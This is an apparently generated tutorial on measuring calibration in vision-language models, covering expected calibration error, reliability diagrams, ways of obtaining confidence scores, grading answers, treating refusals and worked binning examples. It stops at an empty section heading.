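# Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams for vision-language models

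## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text together. Suppose one answers 100 questions about photographs with 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 70 right. That confidence implies about 10 mistakes, but the model made 30. Bad luck is a poor explanation because, if each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, the number of right answers would seldom differ from 90 by more than about six. The model's confidence is about 20 percentage points too high.

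Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, which this model lacks. The two most common tools for measuring the mismatch are expected calibration error (ECE) and reliability diagrams. ECE is a single number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the model's range of confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence to show where in that range they differ. People working on rather different problems developed both tools before vision-language models existed.

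### The definition

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that someone takes as the model's probability that its answer is correct. "Takes as" is deliberate. Plenty of numbers inside a model lie between 0 and 1, and treating one of them as a probability is a hypothesis that data can refute. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by tying the two together:

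$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. The vertical bar means "given that", so the equation means that among answers with confidence exactly $p$, the probability of being correct is $p$. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The model is overconfident at that level if fewer are right, and underconfident if more are.

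The definition must hold for all $p$, so confidence has to match accuracy at every confidence level, not just on average. Suppose a model answers 50 questions at confidence 0.9 and another 50 at 0.5, and gets 35 right in each batch. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but it is 20 points overconfident on the first batch and 20 points underconfident on the second. Comparing the averages would miss these gaps, but ECE detects them because it averages their absolute values.

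The probability in the definition is also taken over a particular population of images and questions, so a single answer, which is either right or wrong, can't be calibrated on its own. A model that is calibrated on holiday photographs may not be calibrated on X-rays. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, argues that a hospital gains little from adopting a screening model developed elsewhere unless the model's probabilities also hold for its own patients.

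Perfect calibration is impossible in practice, as Guo and colleagues note, and it cannot be checked exactly. Confidence varies continuously, so few answers share exactly the same score, and accuracy at each score cannot be estimated from a finite test set. Researchers therefore usually group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

### Accuracy and discrimination are separate properties

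A model can be accurate and badly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, one model that identifies birds in photographs might be right 60% of the time and always give a confidence of 0.6, while another is right 85% of the time and always gives 0.98. The second model is more accurate, but only the first is well calibrated, because its confidence matches how often it is right.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to every answer it gets right and 0.6 to every answer it gets wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, because a user who knew this could pick out every mistake. But it is badly calibrated, because its answers at 0.7 are right 100% of the time rather than 70%, and its answers at 0.6 are right 0% of the time rather than 60%. A model that gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated,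 but its confidence can't be used to find the 30% of answers that are wrong.

Real classifiers show the first pattern. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to sort simulated points into two classes. On 1,000 test points its accuracy was 0.99 and its scores separated the classes almost perfectly, yet its ECE was 0.14. (Discrimination here means separating the two classes, which is closely related to separating right answers from wrong ones.) They then replaced each score with the share of positive cases among earlier points with similar scores. ECE fell to 0.01, while accuracy and separation did not change to two decimal places, so the classifier had already ranked the points well and only the scale of its scores was off.

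### When to rely on an answer and when to send it to a person

Most practical uses of confidence compare it with a threshold. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a disease-diagnosis network that should hand control to doctors when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about what is in the road.

Miscalibration can make such a rule worse than having a person check every answer. Suppose a human check costs 1 unit, an uncaught mistake costs 5, and the checker is always right. Accepting an answer that is correct with probability $p$ costs $5(1-p)$ on average, which is less than 1 when $p$ exceeds 0.8, so the sensible rule is to accept answers with confidence above 0.8 and refer the rest. All 100 answers from the model in the opening case are above this threshold. Based on the model's confidence, the expected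 cost of accepting them is 50 units, but the actual cost is 150 because 30 are wrong. Having a person check every answer would have cost 100.

Underconfidence also wastes money. If a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to 100 answers and 90 of them are right, the rule refers them all at a cost of 100, when accepting them would have cost 50. This is the general argument for calibration in decision theory, where an agent chooses an action by weighing the probabilities of outcomes against their value. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of linear trend estimation* (2022) accordingly treats good calibration as a requirement in many decision problems.

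Someone with enough labelled answers from the same use could find a workable threshold by trial, whether or not 0.8 means 80%. For that purpose only the ordering of the scores matters, which is called discrimination. Calibration becomes necessary when the stakes change from case to case, so that one tuned threshold no longer works, or when a person reads the number and acts on it. It is never sufficient on its own, though. The model that gives 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the rule above sends all its answers to a person, including the 70 in each 100 that were right.

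### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists faced the problem of calibration decades before machine learning researchers did. The US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the resulting sets of forecasts as unique because they were very large and researchers could evaluate them in detail. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters can give such probabilities reliably. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", which is where the reliability diagram gets its name. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, trace back to Murphy and Winkler the complaint that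 the diagram is hard to interpret by eye because it varies with the spread of the forecasts and the choice of bins.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) formalized calibration in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. Their forecaster announces a probability of rain each day and is well calibrated if, for every forecast value $x$, it rains on a fraction $x$ of the days with that forecast. They noted that this is a weak requirement. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is well calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows the climate. They therefore compared calibrated forecasters by their refinement. Roughly, a more refined forecaster makes more forecasts near 0 or 1 while staying calibrated. Some pairs of calibrated forecasters cannot be ranked this way.

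In the same report, DeGroot and Fienberg show that the average of two well-calibrated forecasters need not be well calibrated, which matters when combining models. In their example, one forecaster always announces the base rate and the other always correctly announces 0 or 1. If it rains on 30% of days, the average forecast is 65% on every wet day and 15% on every dry one. This average separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but is always underconfident. The base-rate forecaster is well calibrated but useless for telling wet days from dry ones, and Foster and Hart (2022) argue more generally that a calibration score cannot identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make it arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score, which also takes account of refinement.

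Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* to measure how well they had repaired the probabilities of existing classifiers. They observed that machine learning researchers had studied discrimination far more extensively than calibration. The paper also introduced maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Both measures are based on the reliability diagram. Later papers usually credit ECE to their 2015 paper, the one with the support vector machine, but it already appears in the preprint of January 2014. Both versions use ten bins and cover only yes-or-no outcomes, comparing the predicted probability of "yes" with the share of cases where "yes" was true.

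Guo and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks with many classes, and their paper made it standard there. They binned predictions by the model's confidence in the class it chose, rather than by the probability of "yes", and measured accuracy in each bin rather than the share of positives. A prediction of 0.1 for "yes", which the older scheme puts in a low bin, therefore counts as an answer of "no" with confidence 0.9.

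The best-known comparison in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" is between LeNet, a five-layer network design from the 1990s, and a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2015. Both classified small photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories and 10,000 test images.

| CIFAR-100 test set | LeNet, 5 layers | ResNet, 110 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 44.92% | 27.83% |
| ECE (15 bins) | 4.85% | 16.53% |
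| Largest gap in any bin | 10.25% | 35.5% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 2.02% | 1.26% |

The deeper network makes far fewer mistakes, but its confidence is much further from its accuracy. This calibration error is mostly overconfidence. If it is all overconfidence, the ResNet's average confidence is about 89% and its accuracy is 72%, close to the figures for the model that answered questions about photographs at the start. This surprised Guo and colleagues, because work from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems.

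The two networks differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also varied one feature at a time. ECE grew when they made a ResNet deeper or wider, and when they reduced weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. They do not claim that these changes cause miscalibration, but they suggest a mechanism. The training loss falls as a network puts higher probability on the right class, so a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities on test images got worse.

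The table's last row is the strongest evidence that a model's calibration can improve without any change in its accuracy. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so the ResNet gives the same answers and its error rate stays at 27.83%, while its ECE drops from 16.53% to 1.26%.

The contrast is especially large on CIFAR-100, though. On CIFAR-10, with its ten categories, LeNet's ECE was 3.02% and the ResNet's was 4.6%. On photographs of house numbers, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of only 0.44%, but it misclassified just 1.98% of them, and a model that is right 98% of the time has little room to be overconfident. Most of the networks in the study had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Modern networks in 2017 were generally overconfident, but the degree varied a good deal.

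ECE has since spread beyond machine learning research. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* calls it a common test of whether a model is calibrated, and *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model* applies it to silicon wafer inspection.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

All the classifiers in this history score each outcome on a fixed list and choose one. Vision-language models differ in how closely they follow this pattern. Matching models, of which OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the best known, score how well an image matches a text. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each candidate ("a photo of a heron", "a photo of an egret"), and the model chooses the caption with the highest score. This is close to the setting of Guo and colleagues, except that the user writes the list. Adding a caption can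 change the model's confidence for the same photograph.

Answering models, such as the assistants in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, write text in response to an image and a question. Such a model has no list of candidate answers unless the question supplies one, and its reply may be a paragraph long. The confidence score might come from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, or from a figure it wrote in the reply, such as "90%", and the two may differ. Someone must also decide which replies count as correct before accuracy can be compared with confidence. For example, if the reference answer is "grey heron", they must decide whether to accept "a heron".

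## Getting a confidence score and a correctness label from a vision-language model

Calculating ECE requires a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer, and a label that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The result can vary greatly with how the confidence score is obtained. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about images, ECE was 4.4% using the probability the model assigned to its chosen option and 37.6% using a percentage the model was asked to write down. For GPT-4o-mini on MMStar, a harder benchmark, the written percentage gave the lower ECE, at 19.1% against 43.7%. An ECE figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the method used to get the confidence scores.

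### Matching models: from similarity to probability

A matching model such as CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for each candidate caption. It compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This is not a probability. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, set out the usual conversion, which multiplies each similarity by 100 and then applies a function called softmax:

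$$p_c = \frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and caption $c$, and the sum runs over all captions on the list. The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. The caption with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a heron", 0.26 with "a photo of an egret" and 0.25 with "a photo of a stork". Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 28, 26 and 25. Only the differences between scores affect softmax, so we can subtract 28 from each and compute $e^0 = 1$, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.185, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model's answer is "heron" with a confidence of 0.84.

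Without the multiplier of 100, the same three similarities would give nearly equal probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Applying temperature scaling to CLIP amounts to replacing the 100 with a number fitted to labelled data.

The confidence also depends on the user's list of captions. If the user adds "a photo of a bittern" and its similarity is 0.275, the confidence in "heron" falls from 0.84 to 0.56, although the photograph and the answer are the same. Adding "a photo of a bicycle" with a similarity of 0.15 would have no visible effect. If rewording the heron caption lowers its similarity from 0.28 to 0.27, the confidence on the original list of three also falls, to 0.67. Levine and colleagues therefore treat the wording of the captions and the set of labels as experimental variables, and anyone reporting an ECE for CLIP should publish the captions word for word.

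The confidence depends only on the differences between similarities, so similarities of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 would also give 0.84. It measures how well a caption matches the image relative to the other captions on the list, so it can be high even when none of them describes the photograph. This problem will not appear on a test set where the right label is always on the list, but such a test set makes the correctness column easy to fill, since an answer is right if the chosen caption names the image's labelled class.

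### Answering models: five sources of confidence

An answering model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some providers return these probabilities and others return only text, which often determines the method used to get a confidence score.

| Source of the confidence score | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer itself |
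|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option letter | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Product or mean of token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Probability of "true" for the model's own answer | Token probabilities | One more call |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text only | Several more calls, plus grouping of free-text answers |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or a second call |

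For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option letter is the closest equivalent to CLIP's score. Dang and colleagues end the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:" and read the log-probability of each option's label at the next position. They apply softmax to these values so that the options' probabilities add up to 1, and take the highest as the confidence. Each label has to be a single token for that model, so letters or digits work well.

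This softmax step discards whatever probability lay outside the labels. Suppose the model puts 0.30 on "A", 0.10 on "B", 0.05 each on "C" and "D", and the remaining 0.50 on words like "The" that would start a sentence. After rescaling, "A" has a confidence of 0.60, which hides the half of the probability that was not on any label. Logging the total probability on the labels before rescaling makes this visible, and a low total is a reason to change the prompt. The wording of the options also matters. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large text-only models were well calibrated on questions with visible lettered options, but markedly less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. If the model writes out its reasoning before the letter, the reasoning has often named the option already, and the letter's probability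 is then close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

A free-text answer has no option letter whose probability can serve as the confidence score, but the probabilities of its tokens can be combined into one. If the model writes "a grey heron" with token probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, their product, 0.51, is the probability of writing exactly those words. Their geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 0.80. If the model instead writes "The bird in this photo is a grey heron", with a probability of 0.95 for each of the six extra tokens and no change to the last three, the product falls to 0.38 and the geometric mean rises to 0.90, even though the answer is the same.

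The product is also too low because, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, one answer can be phrased in many ways ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), and the probability is divided among them. The mean doesn't penalize longer answers, but it isn't the probability of any event, and easy words like "the" raise it. Both scores may still rank answers usefully, but there is little reason to read either as the probability that an answer is correct until someone has checked it against labelled data.

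To avoid the problem of paraphrase, Kadavath and colleagues had the model evaluate its answer in a second call. In a version adapted to images, the prompt contains the image, the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token for "true". Every phrasing of an answer leads to the same one-token verdict. In their experiments, the verdicts were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. Models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and including several of the model's other attempts in the prompt improved the verdicts.

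Those models were text-only, and the method can do much worse on images. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) tested it as a baseline on vision-language models and reported an average ECE of 0.388 for Qwen3-VL-30B across their benchmarks. Anyone using it on images should test it first, with and without worked examples.

Repeated sampling gives a confidence score without token probabilities. The tester asks the same question, say, ten times, with the sampling temperature (the model's randomness setting) high enough for the replies to differ. If seven replies are "heron", the confidence in "heron" is 0.7. The tester then grades the most common answer rather than the first, which can change the accuracy as well as the confidence.

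Counting free-text replies requires first deciding which ones mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a related method, groups replies by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Entropy can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so it must be converted to one before it can be used in ECE. Xiao and colleagues note that the grouping can be slow because, in the worst case, a second model compares every pair of replies (45 pairs for ten replies). Dang and colleagues consider repeated calls to a commercial model too expensive for routine use.

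The more basic weakness is that agreement measures how stable an answer is rather than whether it is correct. If a model mistakes every bittern for a heron, all ten replies give the same wrong answer and the confidence is 1.0. The scores also depend on the tester's settings. Less random sampling makes replies agree more often, and ten samples allow only steps of 0.1.

Stated confidence is the cheapest source when only text is available. A short prompt for it might read:

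> Answer the question about the image in a few words. Then, on a new line, write "Confidence:" and a number from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that your answer is correct.

The prompt should state what the confidence score means, because "How confident are you?" could equally be read as a question about the image quality or the difficulty of the question. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, ask the model to reason step by step and then give its answer and confidence between tags, with "80%" as the example confidence. This example might pull replies towards 80%, so it would be sensible to vary it.

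Researchers mean several different things by stated confidence. Dang and colleagues ask the model for a percentage for every option and do not require the percentages to add up to 100, since a model may assign high confidence to two options or to none. Xiao and colleagues ask for two scores from 0 to 10, one for the model's visual perception and one for its reasoning, and combine them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores of 8 and 10 combine to 0.89, and scores of 1 and 10 to 0.18. In top-K prompting, the model lists several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the tester keeps the answer with the highest confidence. Self-reflection prompting asks for the answer first and the confidence in a second round. Xuan and colleagues propose a method in which the model describes the image and rates that description, then answers and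 rates the answer. The ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranged from 0.365 to 0.447 across four such prompts on the same benchmark.

The typical failure is a high stated confidence that has little to do with the evidence. When Xiao and colleagues made a set of visual maths problems unanswerable by removing the images, Qwen3-VL-4B's average stated confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70.

### Deciding which answers are right

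Errors in the correctness labels distort ECE and look like errors in the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 free-text answers at confidence 0.8 and 80 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If the grading rule rejects 20 of the right answers because of their wording, measured accuracy drops to 60% and the model appears overconfident, with an ECE of 20%.

Exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, is the rule most likely to do this. It is reliable for option letters and most whole numbers. But if the reference is "grey heron", it rejects "gray heron", "a grey heron" and "Ardea cinerea". Ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation fixes some of these cases, and a list of accepted synonyms fixes more. The tester still has to decide whether "heron" is specific enough, based on what the answers are for, and should do so before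 seeing the results.

The usual alternative is to have another model compare the answer with the reference. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, some with images, prompts each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini then judges whether the answer is correct, allowing for equivalent formats such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

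A judge model also makes mistakes, and they may all be in the same direction. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), a human scored 100 free-text responses about videos on a scale of 0 to 4 without seeing the judge's scores. The human's scores were 0.65 higher on average, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.83. If a tester used a fixed cut-off to turn scores like these into right and wrong, a harsh judge would make an overconfident model look worse calibrated and an underconfident one look better calibrated.

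A judge's severity can also change over time. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of research on marking law exams, reports that model updates shifted severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The review recommends checking the judge against independent human grades and repeating the check whenever the judge model changes. The human graders should not see earlier grades, because graders who see them agree with them more. Legal essays are much longer than most answers about images, so the size of the shift may not carry over, but the check takes little work, since a hundred answers graded by hand will reveal a large bias. It is also prudent to remove the stated confidence from a reply before judging it, in case "95% sure" affects the verdict.

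Even a perfect judge will mislabel answers if the answer key is wrong. If a model is always right and always gives a confidence of 1.0, but the key is wrong for 5 questions in 100, its measured accuracy is 95% and its ECE is 5%. Errors in the key do the most harm at high confidence, where many answers are right and can be mislabeled as wrong. When two strong models differ by one or two points of ECE, errors in the key could account for the whole difference.

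Very hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answer keys. Before expert review, Phan and colleagues rejected any question that leading models could answer correctly. This kept the benchmark hard, but a question with a wrong key easily passes such a filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. They put the remaining questions through two stages of expert review and invited public corrections after release, which should catch some of these errors. A tester with a smaller budget can reread the questions that several models "missed" with the same answer at high confidence, since wrong keys tend to be concentrated among them.

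### Missing confidences and refusals

Some replies can't be turned into both a confidence score and a correctness label. A model may ignore the requested format, reach the length limit before giving its confidence, or write "fairly sure" instead of a number. Dang and colleagues reduce the problem by turning randomness off and leaving enough room for the full reply. If the format is still wrong, they use a looser text search to find option-and-number pairs. They set any confidence that is still missing to 50 out of 100 and move values outside the range to the nearest limit.

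Assigning 50% confidence to replies that lack one keeps every question in the test, but it also adds invented data to the result. Suppose 10% of replies lack a confidence and 80% of those are correct. Their accuracy is 30 points above the assigned confidence, so if no other answers share their bin, they add 3 points to ECE that are unrelated to the model's confidence. Dropping these replies avoids this, but it may bias the sample if confidences are missing more often on hard questions. Either choice is harmless when only a handful of replies are affected. If there are many, the tester should calculate ECE both ways and report how many replies lacked a confidence.

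Parsing can also produce a wrong score rather than a missing one. A model asked for a number from 0 to 100 may write "0.9" for 90%, and a program that divides by 100 will record 0.009. A cluster of correct answers with confidence below 0.01 is a good sign of this mistake.

Refusals are harder to handle because there is no answer to grade. Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 80 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 72 right. To the other 20 it replies, "I can't tell from this photo. Confidence: 90%." ECE then depends on what the tester does with those 20 replies:

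| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Replies scored | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80 | 90% | 0% |
| Count as wrong, at the stated 0.9 | 100 | 72% | 18% |
| Count as wrong, at a default of 0.5 | 100 | 72% | 10% |
| Count as wrong, at confidence 0 | 100 | 72% | 0% |

The 18% arises because the calculation treats the model's 90% as confidence in an answer it never gave, when the 90% most likely refers to its claim that the photo is unclear. The 10% comes entirely from the default value. Dropping the refusals is the most defensible choice if the goal is to measure how far users can trust the answers they receive. Xuan and colleagues do this on their factual benchmark, computing ECE only over the questions a model attempted.

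If refusals are dropped, models may be scored on different questions. Suppose a second model has the same knowledge but never refuses. It gives the same 80 answers, guesses on the other 20 with confidence 0.9, and gets 4 of the guesses right. Its accuracy is 76% and its ECE is 14%, against 0% for the model that refused. This difference is meaningful if users can ignore a refusal and look elsewhere, but misleading if they need an answer every time. A model that refused all but the easiest questions could also get a very low ECE while being nearly useless. An ECE over attempted questions should therefore appear next to the share of questions attempted. To compare two models directly, the tester can also compute ECE on the questions that both answered.

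## Computing expected calibration error

### From the definition to the formula

Once every answer has a confidence score and a correctness label, computing ECE is simple arithmetic. It estimates a quantity that only unlimited data would reveal, the true calibration error. This is the average distance between a model's confidence and its accuracy at each exact confidence level. If $a(p)$ is the model's accuracy on answers with confidence exactly $p$, the quantity that Guo and colleagues define is

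$$\text{true calibration error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,\hat{P} - a(\hat{P})\,\right|\,\right]$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the confidence score. The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the confidence scores the model actually gives, so a level it uses often counts for more than one it seldom uses.

ECE approximates this by pooling the answers into $M$ bins:

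$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\,\right|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ their mean confidence and $\text{acc}_m$ the share that are correct. The bin's gap is $\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m$, which is positive when the model is overconfident.

The word "expected" fits the first formula better than the second, which contains no expectation. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull therefore prefer "estimated calibration error" in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022). Other papers use "empirical calibration error". All three names shorten to ECE and refer to the binned formula.

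### The calculation on 1,000 answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. (The choice of bins affects the result, as a later section explains.)
2. Put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence score.
3. In each bin, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence. Skip empty bins.
4. Subtract accuracy from mean confidence to get the gap, and take its absolute value.
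5. Multiply each absolute gap by the bin's share of all answers, and add up the results.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about images and its confidence scores fall in the upper five of ten bins:

| Bin | Mean confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.55 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.65 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.0100 |
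| 0.7–0.8 | 0.75 | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.85 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | +0.20 | 0.0600 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.95 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.0800 |
| All | 0.84 | 1,000 | 670 | 0.67 | +0.17 | **0.1750** |

The ECE is 0.175, or 17.5%. The two highest bins contribute 0.14 to this total because they have the largest gaps and hold 70% of the answers.

A program can compute expected calibration error from two running totals for each bin: the sum of the confidence scores and the number of correct answers. The difference between them equals the bin's gap multiplied by its number of answers. In the 0.8–0.9 bin, the scores add up to 255 and 195 answers are correct, a difference of 60. The differences for the five bins are 2.5, 10, 22.5, 60 and 80. They add up to 175, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives an error of 0.175.

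Using the midpoint of a bin in place of its mean confidence can change the result without anyone noticing. If the scores in the top bin average 0.99 and 95% of the answers are right, the gap is 0.04, but using the midpoint of 0.95 would make it zero.

The tester must also decide where to put a score that falls exactly on a bin boundary. Guo and colleagues put 0.9 in the lower bin, and Kängsepp and colleagues put it in the upper one. The choice hardly matters for token probabilities, but it can matter for stated confidences, which are often round numbers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and gets 95, 80 and 85 of them right. It is 10 points underconfident at the first level and 10 points overconfident at the other two. If 0.90 goes in the lower bin, its error cancels the error at 0.85 and the ECE is 3.3%. If 0.90 goes in the upper bin, the ECE is 10%. When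 a model uses only a few distinct values and each has plenty of answers, the tester can avoid the problem by giving each value its own bin, which gives an ECE of 10% here.

### How ECE relates to accuracy and mean confidence

The bottom row of the table shows that mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.17, which is slightly less than the ECE. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy can never be larger than the ECE. To prove this, write $w_m = n_m/n$ for a bin's share of the answers and $g_m$ for its gap. Overall mean confidence is the weighted average of the bins' mean confidences, and overall accuracy is the weighted average of their accuracies, so the difference between them is the weighted average of the gaps. The triangle inequality says that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Therefore

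$$\left|\,\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\right| = \left|\sum_m w_m g_m\right| \le \sum_m w_m \left|g_m\right| = \text{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign, because then nothing cancels in the sum on the left. In the table, the four overconfident bins contribute 0.1725 and the one underconfident bin contributes 0.0025. Their difference, 0.17, is mean confidence minus accuracy, and their sum, 0.175, is the ECE.

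The inequality gives a lower bound on ECE. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer but gets 60% right has an ECE of at least 0.35, whatever bins the tester chooses.

It also helps in reading papers that report accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence, because

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{mean confidence} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

Guo and colleagues tested a LeNet on CIFAR-100 that had an accuracy of 55.08% and an ECE of 4.85%, so its mean confidence was between 50.2% and 59.9%. Mean confidence and ECE bound accuracy in the same way. If mean confidence is 0.95 and ECE is 0.05, accuracy is at least 0.90. These bounds apply only when all the figures come from the same set of answers, so they don't apply if a paper computes accuracy over all questions but ECE only over those the model attempted.

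Comparing overall mean confidence with overall accuracy is the same as computing ECE with a single bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, pooling answers into any number of bins can lower the calibration error but never raise it. On a finite test set, chance differences between confidence and accuracy can push the binned value above the true calibration error.

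### Maximum, root-mean-square and signed error

Other measures summarize the same gaps differently:

| Measure | Calculation | Value for the 1,000 answers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | Weighted average of the gaps | +0.17 | Is the model overconfident or underconfident on balance? |
| ECE | Weighted average of the absolute gaps | 0.175 | How far is confidence from accuracy on average? |
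| Root-mean-square calibration error | Square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps | 0.180 | How far is it on average, if large gaps count for more? |
| Maximum calibration error | Largest absolute gap | 0.20 | How far is it in the worst bin? |

With the same bins, the four values always follow this order of size, though some or all may be equal. The order uses the absolute value of the first.

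Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, where a large error at any confidence level could do harm. However, this measure does not weight bins by how many answers they hold, so it is hard to interpret without the number of answers in the bin it came from. If the model gave two more answers at confidence 0.45 and both were wrong, the maximum would rise from 0.20 to 0.45, while ECE would rise only from 0.175 to 0.176.

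Models with the same ECE can have different root-mean-square errors. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.10 in every bin, and another has a gap of 0.20 for half its answers and none for the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but their root-mean-square errors are 0.10 and 0.14. The square of this measure is one component of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. Some papers report the squared value instead. For the 1,000 answers, it would be 0.0325, which could be mistaken for a very good ECE.

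Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, recommend squared gaps over absolute ones, partly because measures based on squared gaps were more consistent in how they ranked models by calibration. Their evidence, from rankings of ten models on each of three image datasets, is mixed. The average rank correlation between measures was higher with squared gaps on CIFAR-10 (0.60 against 0.43) and on pictures of clothing (0.27 against 0.20), but lower on handwritten digits (0.19 against 0.35). Both kinds of measure are valid, and ECE, which uses absolute gaps, is easier to explain.

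Signed error is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a version that averages it over many bin widths to reduce noise, but the averaging has no effect if each bin's gap is computed from its mean confidence. Lane's formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, which makes overconfidence negative, so a paper should state its sign convention. Because positive and negative gaps cancel, a signed error near zero is hard to interpret without the ECE.

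Reporting the overconfident and underconfident parts separately avoids this cancellation. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove that for two classes the true calibration error equals the sum of the two parts. The binned version splits the same way. For the 1,000 answers, the overconfident and underconfident parts are 0.1725 and 0.0025. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the signed error.

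### Errors in the other probabilities

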